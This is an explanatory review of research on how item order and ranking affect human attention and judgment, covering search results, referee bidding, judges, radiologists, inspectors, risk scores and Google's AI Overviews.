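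In the two high-energy fields, Haque and Ginsparg also found that the last papers on the list got more readers and citations than those in the middle, a boost almost as large as the one at the top. This was partly because about a fifth of these fields' web readers used a page that showed the list in reverse. Others may have skimmed the middle and concentrated again when they saw that the end was near. The effect was weaker in the longer astrophysics lists. A queue that keeps refilling has no visible end, so analysts would have no such cue to concentrate again.

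Dietrich argues that scientists don't cite papers without a reason, so the extra citations at the top of the astrophysics lists imply that they overlooked papers lower down that they should have cited. That is plausible for some papers, but Haque and Ginsparg suggest that many may be interchangeable. If three papers would support the same point, citing the one listed first benefits its author and does little harm to science.

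### Referees choosing what to review

Before a computer science conference, referees usually bid on a list of submissions by marking which they would and would not like to review. *Capitalizing on Order Effects in the Bids of Peer-Reviewed Conferences* (Cabanac and Preuss, 2013) analysed 157,332 bids by 2,989 referees on 7,351 papers at 42 conferences, which listed papers in order of submission. Papers further down the list received fewer bids at 33 of the 42 conferences. If order made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

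The counts appear to include negative bids and declared conflicts of interest, which made up 56 percent of the total. A referee who bids against a paper has at least looked at its title, so a fall in bids of every kind suggests that referees didn't examine the later papers.

The main weakness is that nobody randomized the order. Late papers may be hastier or on less popular topics. Cabanac and Preuss argue that quality can't have affected the bids because referees saw only titles and abstracts, but an expert can usually tell a paper's topic from its abstract, and something about its quality. On the other hand, the measured effect may be too small, because the software let referees filter the list by keyword, and those who did may never have scrolled through it.

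Rozencweig, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment*, randomized the order, but with 338 online workers instead of referees. The workers chose from 550 real papers and earned more if the papers they were assigned contained keywords on their personal lists. Those who took the task seriously chose papers that were, on average, about 70 places higher (13 percent of the list's length) than the ones they passed over. Order affected choices of both relevant and irrelevant papers, although relevance mattered more. In a companion test with 42 real referees and 93 papers, one group of 14 showed a similar tendency, barely distinguishable from chance, and the other 28 showed almost none. The referees saw the papers in order of submission, so the evidence about experts remains mostly observational.

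Neglect during bidding affects the reviews. At the 42 conferences, referees who had not bid on a paper wrote 42 percent of the reviews, and referees were less confident about such papers than about those they had asked for. *A SUPER\* Algorithm to Optimize Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2020) points out that sorting each list by how well papers match the referee's expertise can still leave a paper neglected, because one that is a poor match for everyone appears far down every list. Cabanac and Preuss propose putting the papers with the fewest bids first, so that the referees' bias toward the top of the list brings those papers more bids.

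### Training, task and duty

Subject knowledge evidently doesn't remove position bias. Economists, physicists and computer scientists could judge the entries on their lists as well as anyone, and papers near the top still did better. However, these studies measure what experts do when they are allowed to skim. Nobody required them to read the whole list, and a physicist who misses a paper in the morning can find it later by searching.

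Job experience doesn't explain how far professional searchers read. The lawyers in the survey had spent an average of 14 years in their current role and the health searchers 12, yet the health searchers reported examining eight times as many results. The difference in their tasks fits this gap better, since health searchers more often need to find everything relevant. Training in search methods probably affects the choice of tools more directly, by teaching people to build a set they can read in full instead of reading down a ranking until they lose interest.

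The effect of duty on how far people read is hard to separate from that of the task, because people who need high recall often must also document their searches. Lawyers are an exception. They reported short searches, even though a lawyer who relies on an overruled case is in serious trouble. Being answerable for the outcome may therefore do less to lengthen searches than having to show the search itself, as health librarians do when they publish their strategies. The referees also fit this explanation, since they owed the conference a careful review of each assigned paper, but nobody checked how much of the list they had read before bidding. An office that wants its staff to read to rank 300 would probably have to make that reading part of the job, record it, and check whether the items near the bottom got more than a glance.

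## Order effects among professionals who decide case after case

A physicist can skim the day's papers, but a judge has to rule on every case and a lecturer has to grade every essay. Even when people can't skip a case, its place in the sequence may affect how closely they examine it and how they judge it.

Researchers can detect an order effect only if the order is unrelated to the merits of the cases. Courts and hospitals rarely randomize it, so much of the argument about these studies is over whether the order was close enough to random.

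### Expecting decisions to alternate

People expect random sequences to alternate more than they do. In slides about their research, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) compare a typical imagined series of 21 coin flips, which never has more than two identical results in a row, with a real one that has a run of five heads and a run of five tails. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. A judge who has just granted asylum three times may similarly suspect that the fourth applicant doesn't deserve it.

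Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested whether one decision affected the next among American asylum judges, loan officers in a field experiment in India, and baseball umpires. The merits of one case did little to predict the merits of the next, so decisions should not have depended on the one before. In all three settings, people alternated between decisions more often than the merits could explain. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting the previous request, and loan officers were up to 8 points more likely to reject an application after approving one. Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike.

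The tendency was stronger after longer streaks, when successive cases were similar or close in time, and among less experienced people. It was also stronger when people had less incentive to be accurate, which suggests that taking more care can reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that the gambler's fallacy fitted the evidence better than quotas, learning or a wish to treat everyone fairly.

The evidence on asylum judges does not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a middling claim looks weak because the previous one was strong. The gambler's fallacy depends on what the judge decided last time, while contrast depends on how strong the last claim was. The two are hard to separate because strong claims are usually granted.

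### The pull of the previous image

In quick visual work, people often make the opposite error and see an image as more like the previous one than it is. Vision researchers call this serial dependence. It probably helps in daily life, where objects seldom change from one second to the next, but it can mislead a radiologist, whose next image usually belongs to a different patient.

Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, tested 15 radiologists at a conference in Chicago, 13 of whom finished. Each saw a blurred grey shape, standing in for a tumour, on a section of a real mammogram for half a second. They then adjusted a second shape until it matched what they had seen, and repeated this 255 times with shapes in random order. On average, their answers shifted towards the shape they had seen in the previous trial by about 13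 percent of the difference between that shape and the current one. The answers of students with no medical training shifted by about 14 percent.

The shift occurred only when successive shapes were fairly similar and, among the radiologists, close together on the screen, so people were probably not just repeating their last keystrokes. But radiologists normally look at a mammogram for much longer than half a second, and real tumours vary in more than outline. Manassi and colleagues also cite experiments in which longer exposure had the opposite effect, making tissue of medium density look denser after a series of fatty images.

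Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, analysed about 756,000 judgments from a more realistic task. The 1,137 participants, mostly medical students, used an app to label photographs of real skin lesions as benign or malignant. The order was random, and the app told users after each answer whether they were right. The previous image raised the error rate by up to 4.1 percentage points when the two lesions looked moderately similar in malignancy. The effect faded over the next few images.

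### Parole decisions before and after a break

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known study of order effects among professionals. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made in Israeli parole hearings on 50 days over ten months. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that repeated decisions had mentally depleted the judges, so they made the easier choice and refused parole.

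Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in the same year that the order of cases was not random. They had talked to people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. These prisoners are also less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline was still as large.

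Glöckner had a separate objection, which would hold even if the order of cases were random. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge with five minutes left before lunch postpones any case that looks too long to finish. In Glöckner's simulation, 12 percent of the favourable cases would fit into that time, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. If 36 percent of all cases deserve parole, only about 13 percent of those that fit will deserve it:

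(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The postponed case, which is more likely than average to end in a favourable ruling, then becomes the first one after the break. A simulated judge who made no errors and never tired therefore showed much the same decline in favourable rulings as real judges.

This explanation requires judges, or their staff, to guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues said judges didn't know the case's details in advance. When Glöckner removed the guessing, most of the decline disappeared. A drop of roughly 15 percent remained, because the original analysis had left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session and Glöckner had assumed that successive rulings were slightly correlated.

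The size of the original effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 percent is equivalent to almost two standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Real hearings may be more tiring than laboratory tasks, but probably not by enough to explain so large a difference.

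Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) offer some support for the original finding in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. They collected new data on Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008 and found a "similar, though weaker, pattern". The pattern held among prisoners with and without lawyers, and 11 other recorded characteristics were balanced across positions in the session. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges' planning of session lengths was the main cause. But two of the four researchers worked on the original study, so a replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

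Meier and colleagues then used the order of hearings to estimate what early release does to prisoners. Each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If this estimate is right, the extra refusals late in a session did not protect the public. The estimate assumes that a prisoner's place in the session affected later crime only through the judge's decision.

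Evidence from American courts points to a much smaller effect. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, which covers a large set of first hearings in a big city, reports that release rates declined modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner but not during the rest of each session. If food and rest restored the judges, the rates should have recovered after meals, but they did not. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) examines traffic cases in one Arkansas county in 2019 and 2020. Judges dismissed fewer charges towards the end of arraignment sessions, but the other type of hearing didn't show this pattern.

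Judges probably become somewhat less lenient during some kinds of session, but the fall from 65 percent to almost zero is not a credible measure of fatigue, and hunger is a poorly supported explanation. People still cite the figure in arguments about human bias. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, argues against using it to justify artificial intelligence in law.

### Grading in alphabetical order

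Canvas, a widely used online system for coursework, lists students' submissions alphabetically by surname unless the grader changes the order. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li) uses records from a large American university for 2014 to 2022. Its main sample contains 10 million grades given by people.

Submissions that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjustments for students' earlier grades and other characteristics. That is 2 points on an assignment with a standard deviation of 10 points. The decline also appeared where graders worked in an order unrelated to surnames. Comments on later submissions were more negative and less polite, and the students who received them asked for regrading more often than others with the same score. These requests are some evidence that graders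 became less accurate, though harsh comments could also lead students to contest a fair grade.

When graders worked from A to Z, students with surnames late in the alphabet got lower marks than similar students whose work was graded in no particular order. The disadvantage shifted to students with early surnames when graders worked from Z to A. Differences between students with early and late surnames can't easily explain both results.

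The size of the surname effect is less clear. The paper's text gives a loss of about 0.15 standard deviations for students with surnames from U to Z, but its chart shows about 0.015. KQED reports a gap of around 0.6 points out of 100 between the first and last groups of surnames, which fits the chart better. If the smaller figure is correct, most of the 0.2 decline probably has another cause. Pei and colleagues dated each grade by its last change, so a submission counted as late if the grader set it aside or returned to it. Graders may leave weak or confusing work until the end.

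### When true cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets, such as tumours or weapons, when few cases contain one. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Targets are even rarer in medical screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

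Researchers use two measures to find out what has changed. Sensitivity (d′) is how well someone can tell targets from everything else. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target, and a higher value means more caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets that people report, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets they report, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. In this invented example, sensitivity is 2 in both rows and only the criterion changes.

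| Criterion | Targets missed | False alarms among other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 4.5% |

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average may be too high, because shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies and usable data were available for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

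It often makes sense to be more cautious about flagging cases when targets are rare. Among 1,000 cases with 20 targets, moving from the first row of the table to the second would miss between four and five more targets but raise about 112 fewer false alarms. The change is worthwhile unless a miss does at least 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed cancer or bomb may well do that much harm, unlike a missed spelling mistake.

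People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. In the experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, participants looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. Someone can therefore open every case and not examine the part that matters.

Professional training doesn't seem to prevent any of this. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or security officers). In the most realistic test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. They must have known the later session was a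 test, so extra care may explain part of the improvement.

Feedback makes the shift larger. People who learn after every case whether they were right are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct, which probably teaches them how rare targets are. In some tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. As one category became rarer, people started to put items in it that they would previously have left out. In more realistic search tasks, withholding feedback has mostly removed the extra caution without producing this reversal.

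The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of cases with many targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding test cases with known answers did not improve detection more than having two people read each image.

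### What sorting by score would change

Most of these studies used cases in random order, or in an order meant to be unrelated to their merits. A prioritized queue instead puts cases with similar scores next to each other.

The gambler's fallacy is a mistake because a streak in a random sequence doesn't help predict the next case. In a sorted queue a streak does help, since a case that follows ten good ones probably has a high score too. A reviewer who still expected alternation would reject some good cases near the top and, after a long run of rejections, accept some poor ones near the bottom. A reviewer who knows the queue is sorted may not expect alternation.

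Serial dependence should do less harm when the correct decision is the same for neighbouring cases, as it mostly is near the bottom of a good ranking. But a true case among many false ones would look more like its neighbours than it should. A contrast effect would instead help that case stand out. The experiments used images, so it is uncertain whether either effect would be noticeable in written reports.

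Any decline over a session would fall mainly on low-scored cases, and on the same kinds of case every day, as alphabetical order on Canvas repeatedly puts the same students last. It would be hard to tell from the records whether reviewers were tired or the late cases were poor. Starting some sessions partway down the queue would help separate these explanations.

Sorting creates the conditions for the low-prevalence effect, which doesn't depend on random order. Suppose 45 of 900 cases are true and a good model places most of them near the top. The miss rates in this table are invented, but they rise as prevalence falls, as in the experiments.

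| Ranks | True cases | Prevalence | Miss rate | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 30 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 101–300 | 10 | 5% | 20% | 2 |
| 301–900 | 5 | 0.8% | 30% | 1.5 |

Reviewers would miss 6.5 true cases on average. If the same queue were in random order, prevalence would be 5 percent throughout, and at a miss rate of 20 percent they would miss 9. Sorting can therefore reduce total misses, even though reviewers do worse at the bottom. But the true cases at the bottom are the ones the model badly underrated, and catching them is a large part of why people check its work.

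Hiding the scores would not solve this problem, because reviewers would still notice that they had found nothing for hours. Trust bias is different because it requires reviewers to know or guess a case's rank. Mixing some high-scored cases into the lower part of the queue would raise prevalence there but delay those cases. Most experiments compare fixed levels of prevalence, not a gradual decline over a day's work, so it is uncertain how quickly reviewers would adjust in either direction.

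## Inspectors, radiologists and others who work from prioritized lists

Restaurant inspectors work from a list of addresses, radiologists from a screen of waiting scans, and tax inspectors from a year's audit plan. Within limits, they can choose which case to take next and how closely to examine it. Their work is more like an analyst's queue than web search is, and they often skip the top case for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

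### Restaurant inspectors

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) analyses a new kind of list that the inspection department of a large American city tried out in early 2016. Every two weeks, each inspector ranked the restaurants they meant to visit. The city then added restaurants that two algorithms had ranked highly. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other also used reviews and other data from Yelp. City staff shuffled the combined list and asked the inspector to work down it. They told the inspector that the additions came from data, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

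The lists were too long to finish, and inspectors visited only 361 of 1,042 restaurants. They visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, and 28 percent of those that only one of the algorithms had. The two shares would have been about equal if the inspectors had worked down the shuffled lists as asked.

The city gave each violation 1, 2 or 5 points, depending on how serious it was. The inspectors' own picks averaged 6.8 points, and the algorithms' picks averaged about 5 points more, equal to one extra violation of the most serious kind. Inspectors lost less by departing from the list than that gap suggests, because the lists included many of their own picks. If they had split the same number of visits between the algorithms' picks and their own in the list's proportions, they would have found about 10 percent more points, going by the study's averages.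 Even that estimate assumes that the algorithms' picks they skipped would have averaged as many points as the ones they visited.

Inspectors later mostly blamed distance for skipping the algorithms' restaurants, but they had often skipped one that was closer than the next restaurant they visited. Their own picks weren't significantly more overdue for a visit either. They favoured older restaurants, with an average age of 7.3 years against 1.7 and 3.2 for the two algorithms, and reportedly believed that chains and seafood restaurants had more violations. They seem to have followed a ranking of their own. In the final version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) judge the inspectors slightly more favourably, concluding that they partly had the department's other goals in mind but did not do substantially better on those goals overall.

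Because the city shuffled the lists, comparing restaurants near the top with those near the bottom could have measured position bias cleanly. Glaeser and colleagues instead compared restaurants by who had picked them. The pilot is therefore good evidence that inspectors preferred their own choices, but it doesn't show how much being near the top affected a restaurant's chance of being inspected.

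Inspectors elsewhere are also reluctant to use such lists. In one of the 29 other departments the team interviewed, 39 percent of 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations, and only 17 percent of the rest used them every week.

### Radiologists who read out of turn

Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million readings by radiologists who were supposed to read scans in order of arrival but could choose a different order. The system assigned scans to doctors' queues at random, which helps separate the effect of reading out of turn from differences between the scans.

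The radiologists favoured scans similar to the one they had just read and scans they expected to finish quickly. They departed from the order more often as they gained experience and when the queue was longer or more varied. Length would have some effect even if they chose at random, since they would pick the first scan less often from a longer queue.

Radiologists saved time when similar scans happened to come up one after another, but they lost time overall when they grouped the scans themselves, probably because they had to look through the queue and choose. In one version of the analysis, a new radiologist took about 8 percent longer over a scan read out of turn than over a comparable one read in order. Choosing the quickest type of scan added roughly another 4 percent. The 8 percent penalty shrank by only about 0.03 percentage points with every thousand scans a radiologist had read.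 According to Health Imaging, a trade publication, the researchers calculated that keeping to the order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised profits by 3 percent.

These figures measure speed, not accuracy. The list ordered scans only by arrival time, so a radiologist who read them out of order was not ignoring a warning about the patient. Departing from a list ranked by a score could do more harm, or more good if the score were poor.

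A later study examined a system in which hospitals did set priorities. *As patients wait for imaging results* (Morrissette, 2023) describes research by Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues on 2.1 million scans read by 115 radiologists who worked from home and chose scans from a shared pool. Many such radiologists earn a fixed amount for each type of scan, however long it takes. Those in the study often took lower-priority scans that paid well for the work involved while higher-priority ones were waiting.

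The radiologists did not neglect medically urgent patients. Delays were most common among "expedited" scans, the third of four priority levels, and some were long. Expedited scans are no more medically urgent than routine ones, but a hospital may need the result to discharge a patient and free a bed. The radiologists evidently paid less attention to priorities set for administrative reasons than to those set for patient safety. Quiroga suggests temporarily hiding well-paid routine scans when expedited ones are close to their deadlines.

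The hospitals' priority levels reflected the scans' urgency, so the study can't show how a higher level would have affected the same scan. It does show that workers can follow the broad bands of a ranking and largely ignore the finer distinctions within them. An analyst might likewise deal promptly with anything marked critical but treat ranks 40 and 90 about the same.

Artificial intelligence can now reorder such lists by what a scan appears to contain. Health Imaging reports that two imaging experts in Wisconsin, O'Connor and Bhalla, responded to one of these studies, by O'Neill and colleagues, and asked whether radiologists should use AI to choose what to read next. They pointed out that the study covered only CT scans without contrast dye, read during normal hours. That limitation matters because many reading lists mix different types of examination, which gives radiologists more quick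 or familiar alternatives to whatever the software puts first.

### Easy patients on a busy shift

Doctors in an emergency department also choose from a shared queue. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2017; a working paper that became a journal article in 2020) analysed more than 90,000 visits to one American hospital over two years. A nurse rated how serious each patient's condition was, and doctors then picked patients from a computer list. The researchers counted the less serious cases, 18 percent of the total, as easy.

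Each additional patient already in a doctor's care raised the odds that the next pick would be an easy one by 18 percent. For example, if a doctor with two patients chose an easy one 20 percent of the time, the same doctor with six patients would do so about 33 percent of the time. Patients arrived unpredictably, so a doctor's workload should have had little to do with how serious the waiting patients' conditions were.

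Taking an easy patient makes some sense for a doctor who is already busy, because at an average workload easy patients stayed in the doctor's care for a little over half as long as other patients. But KC and colleagues found that the doctors most inclined to choose easy patients when busy took 5.6 percent longer per patient overall, after adjusting for difficulty. They suggest that these doctors learned less because they avoided hard cases. The reverse is also possible, since slower doctors may need easy cases more when work piles up, so this finding is less secure than the one about choices under pressure.

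It is best not to rely on the laboratory experiments in the same paper. Francesca Gino was responsible for them, and her co-authors told the Many Co-Authors project, which traces the data behind her papers, that they had never had the raw data. The project began after allegations of data falsification in some of her other work, which she denies. A co-author also told the project that she had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data.

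A searcher who looks at the first result and moves on has usually decided that it isn't what they want, but a busy doctor may skip a patient because the case is serious enough to take hours. A click model would treat both skips as evidence of low relevance. If an intelligence office trained its scoring system on which reports analysts opened first, the system could learn to put short, simple reports at the top and move those that take more work down.

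The position-based model also assumes that the chance of examination depends only on rank. In these workplaces, it depends on how long the case will take, what the worker has just finished, how much the job pays and how much other work is waiting. Rank still has some influence, but no single attention curve could describe it. The effect of skipping a case also varies by workplace. An emergency patient stays in the queue until a doctor sees them, so skipping them delays their care, whereas inspectors may never visit a restaurant on a list they can't finish.

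### When workers know better than the list

Departing from a list is a mistake only if the list is better than the worker's judgment, and in Senegal it apparently was not. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. Like the American restaurant inspectors, the tax inspectors were less willing to act on the algorithm's picks, which were 17 percentage points less likely to be audited than their own. But the audits the algorithm selected detected 47 percent less evasion than those the inspectors selected, and were less cost-effective.

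The researchers attribute this to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the available data. They estimate that even a machine-learning system would have detected only moderately more evasion. Past violations are probably a better guide to conditions in a restaurant's kitchen than tax returns are to what a company has failed to report.

The inspectors may also have tried harder with the companies they had chosen. An audit's yield depends on how carefully the inspectors look and how much there is to find, and this experiment can't easily separate the two. An earlier seminar abstract by Brockmeyer reported that audits of the companies the algorithm chose were faster and needed fewer staff, which could mean that those companies were simpler or that the auditors were less determined. The abstract also reported that both groups of audits detected similar amounts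 of evasion. The estimate has therefore changed considerably between versions, which is a reason to treat the 47 percent figure with caution.

A prioritized list can also work badly when cases aren't matched to the people best placed to handle them. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested automated case assignment in environmental enforcement in Peru, where managers normally give complex cases to experienced analysts. When automated assignment replaced the managers' choices, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. A queue in which the next report goes to whoever is free could have the same problem if some reports require a particular language or knowledge of shipping.

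In the same experiment, the researchers randomly varied suggested completion dates from case to case, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. Because the dates were unrelated to the cases' merits, this is unusually clean evidence that a signal of urgency can itself change what people do. But the result only covers when people finished, and they may have finished on time by working less carefully or leaving other cases for later.

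### Scores and the effort they attract

When workers see a score as well as a ranking, the score can affect how they judge a case they have already opened. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested this on 4,752 referrals to a county child-protection agency over 14 months. Randomization determined whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, they arranged more foster care and other services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

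This resembles trust bias, because people treated a case differently based on its score. But the fall in later referrals suggests that the score gave them useful information. Trust in a score becomes a bias when people give it more weight than it deserves, and showing them the same children's records with and without a score can't show when that happens. To test for it, researchers would have to give some cases wrong scores, which no agency could responsibly allow with children at risk.

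*Routinized Deference* (2025) gives a less favourable account. It compares American child-protection agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms, and finds that investigations did not increase and the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. It attributes these results to staff under time pressure defaulting to the algorithm's recommendation and shifting from analysing cases to checking the output. However, agencies chose when to adopt the software, so other changes may have contributed. The confirmation rate could also have fallen because different families were investigated, even if staff examined each one as carefully as before.

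The two studies are compatible if people use a score well when they have time to read the records and rely on it too much when they don't. Neither study tested this directly. That would be worrying for a long queue, which is most useful when staff are short of time.

People may also distribute effort according to what they might be blamed for. Körtner describes how caseworkers who help unemployed people shifted effort between clients after seeing an algorithm's predictions. The proposed explanation is that a client who stays unemployed longer than predicted reflects badly on the caseworker. An analyst could have a similar reason to take special care over high-scored reports, because missing one would be harder to defend than missing a report the system had also rated unimportant.

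### Time per case

The table shows how these studies differ on two points that matter for attention decay.

| Workers | Basis of the order or priority | Did rank or priority vary independently of the case? | Time measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant inspectors | Shuffled list | Yes, but the analysis compared who picked each restaurant | None |
| Radiologists reading in order of arrival | Arrival time | Largely | Reading time |
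| Radiologists paid per scan | Hospital's priority level | No | Delay |
| Emergency doctors | Nurse's rating of severity | No | Time in the doctor's care |
| Tax inspectors | Own choice or risk score | No | Length of audit |
| Environmental analysts | Suggested completion date | Yes | Whether the case finished on time |
| Child-protection supervisors | Risk score | No, only whether they saw the score | None |

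None of them measured how long people spent on the same case at different places in a score-ordered list. The delays and completion rates describe only how soon a case gets attention, so we can't tell how far scrutiny falls from the top of such a list to the bottom among the cases that people open.

The radiologists who read in order of arrival come closest. Their reading time fell by about 0.04 percent with each additional scan in a shift, or roughly 4 percent over a hundred scans. This small decline could reflect practice as easily as haste. Their lists had no scores, so the order gave them no reason to think later scans were less likely to matter. 2 Minute Medicine's *Changing order of mammogram readings not linked to improved cancer detection rate* summarizes a randomized trial in which reading order had no significant effect on how many cancers readers detected. The order in that trial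 was not based on a prediction about each patient either.

The distinction between position and score is especially important for people who clear a queue. When they finish one report, the next moves to the top of the screen, so a report that began at rank 300 may be first when someone opens it. Its position on the screen is then no disadvantage, but its low score might still count against it, as might the hour of the shift or the long run of worthless reports before it. A web search page doesn't separate these influences in the same way, because a result at rank 8 is still at rank 8 when someone reads it.

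Computer security is a promising place to measure this. Staff in a security operations centre check alerts about possible break-ins to an organisation's networks, often in order of a severity score, and their software can record when they open and close each alert. Few, if any, published field experiments seem to have randomly varied an alert's rank while recording how long staff spend on it. Because serious alerts naturally take longer to investigate, a study would need to compare how long different analysts spend on similar alerts, or copies of the same harmless test alert, that were given different scores.

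## AI summaries and language models as readers of the list

Since 2024, Google has shown AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above the ranked results of many searches. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes each summary from a handful of web pages. Someone who reads only the summary examines none of the results below it and depends on what the model selected from those pages. Position affects how people divide their attention between the summary and the list. The order in which a model receives items can also change which ones it ranks first.

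### Clicks and session endings

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. When a results page had an AI overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits and a source cited in the overview on about 1 percent. When there was no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 16 percent of visits to other pages.

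These differences remained after adjustments for query length and phrasing and for each person's habits, but the study was observational. Google shows overviews more often for questions, which a short answer may satisfy anyway. The team collected the results pages in April, so some people recorded as seeing an overview may not have seen one.

A randomized experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had American volunteers install a browser extension in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed any overview and moved the results up to fill the gap, while 396 others saw Google's normal pages. On searches that triggered an overview, the group that saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, and the group that didn't made 0.61. The first group clicked on no outside site in 72 percent of these searches, compared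 with 54 percent for the second. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike.

The experiment shows that overviews reduce clicks, but it didn't measure how often people ended their sessions. An experiment at The Washington Post did. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site in autumn 2024. Some saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. They were 21 percentage points less likely to click an ordinary result after a search, but 14 points more likely to open a cited article and 11 points more likely to search again without opening one. In both groups, about 21 percent of searches ended the session.

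So it is less certain that summaries make people leave. The Post's readers were on a news site and may have wanted something to read, whereas many Google users want a single fact. The Pew figures may also partly reflect which searches get an AI overview.

### Whether the summary replaces rank 1

An AI summary gets a larger share of attention than the first result gets in a list without one. In the eye-tracking study by Allawati and colleagues, people spent 59 percent of their looking time on the summary and 9 percent on the first link. In the 2020 experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who saw only links, with no direct answer above them, spent 31 percent on the first link, 11 percent on the fourth and 7 percent on the fifth. So the first link below a summary got about the same share as the fourth or fifth link in a plain list, though the two studies used different pages and participants.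 The summary's length doesn't explain its lead, since people spent 170 milliseconds per word on it and about 100 on the first link.

Agarwal and Sen's data show how the clicks on ordinary results changed when the overview was at the top of the page.

| Rank of the result | Clicks per search, overview hidden | Clicks per search, overview shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
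| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Rank 1 lost the most clicks, but all three ranks lost roughly half of theirs or slightly more. Perhaps half of the people who would have clicked stop at the overview, and the rest use the list as usual. The overview may instead act as a new first item that moves every link down one place. Clicks already fall by about half from one rank to the next, so the two explanations predict nearly the same figures. The overview also pushes the links down the screen, so some people may stop because the links are harder to reach rather than because they have their answer.

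When Google placed the overview lower on the page, clicks were about the same whether it was shown (0.68 per search) or hidden (0.69). This suggests that the effect depends on the overview being at the top. But Google chose where to put each overview, and it may put them lower when people want a website more than an answer.

In a later account of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews produced only about 8 percent of all clicks, so the summary doesn't get the clicks that rank 1 used to get. A search without a click may therefore mean that the summary answered the question, that it put the reader off, or that the reader never got as far as the links. Engineers who infer relevance from clicks already had trouble interpreting a missing click, and summaries make this harder.

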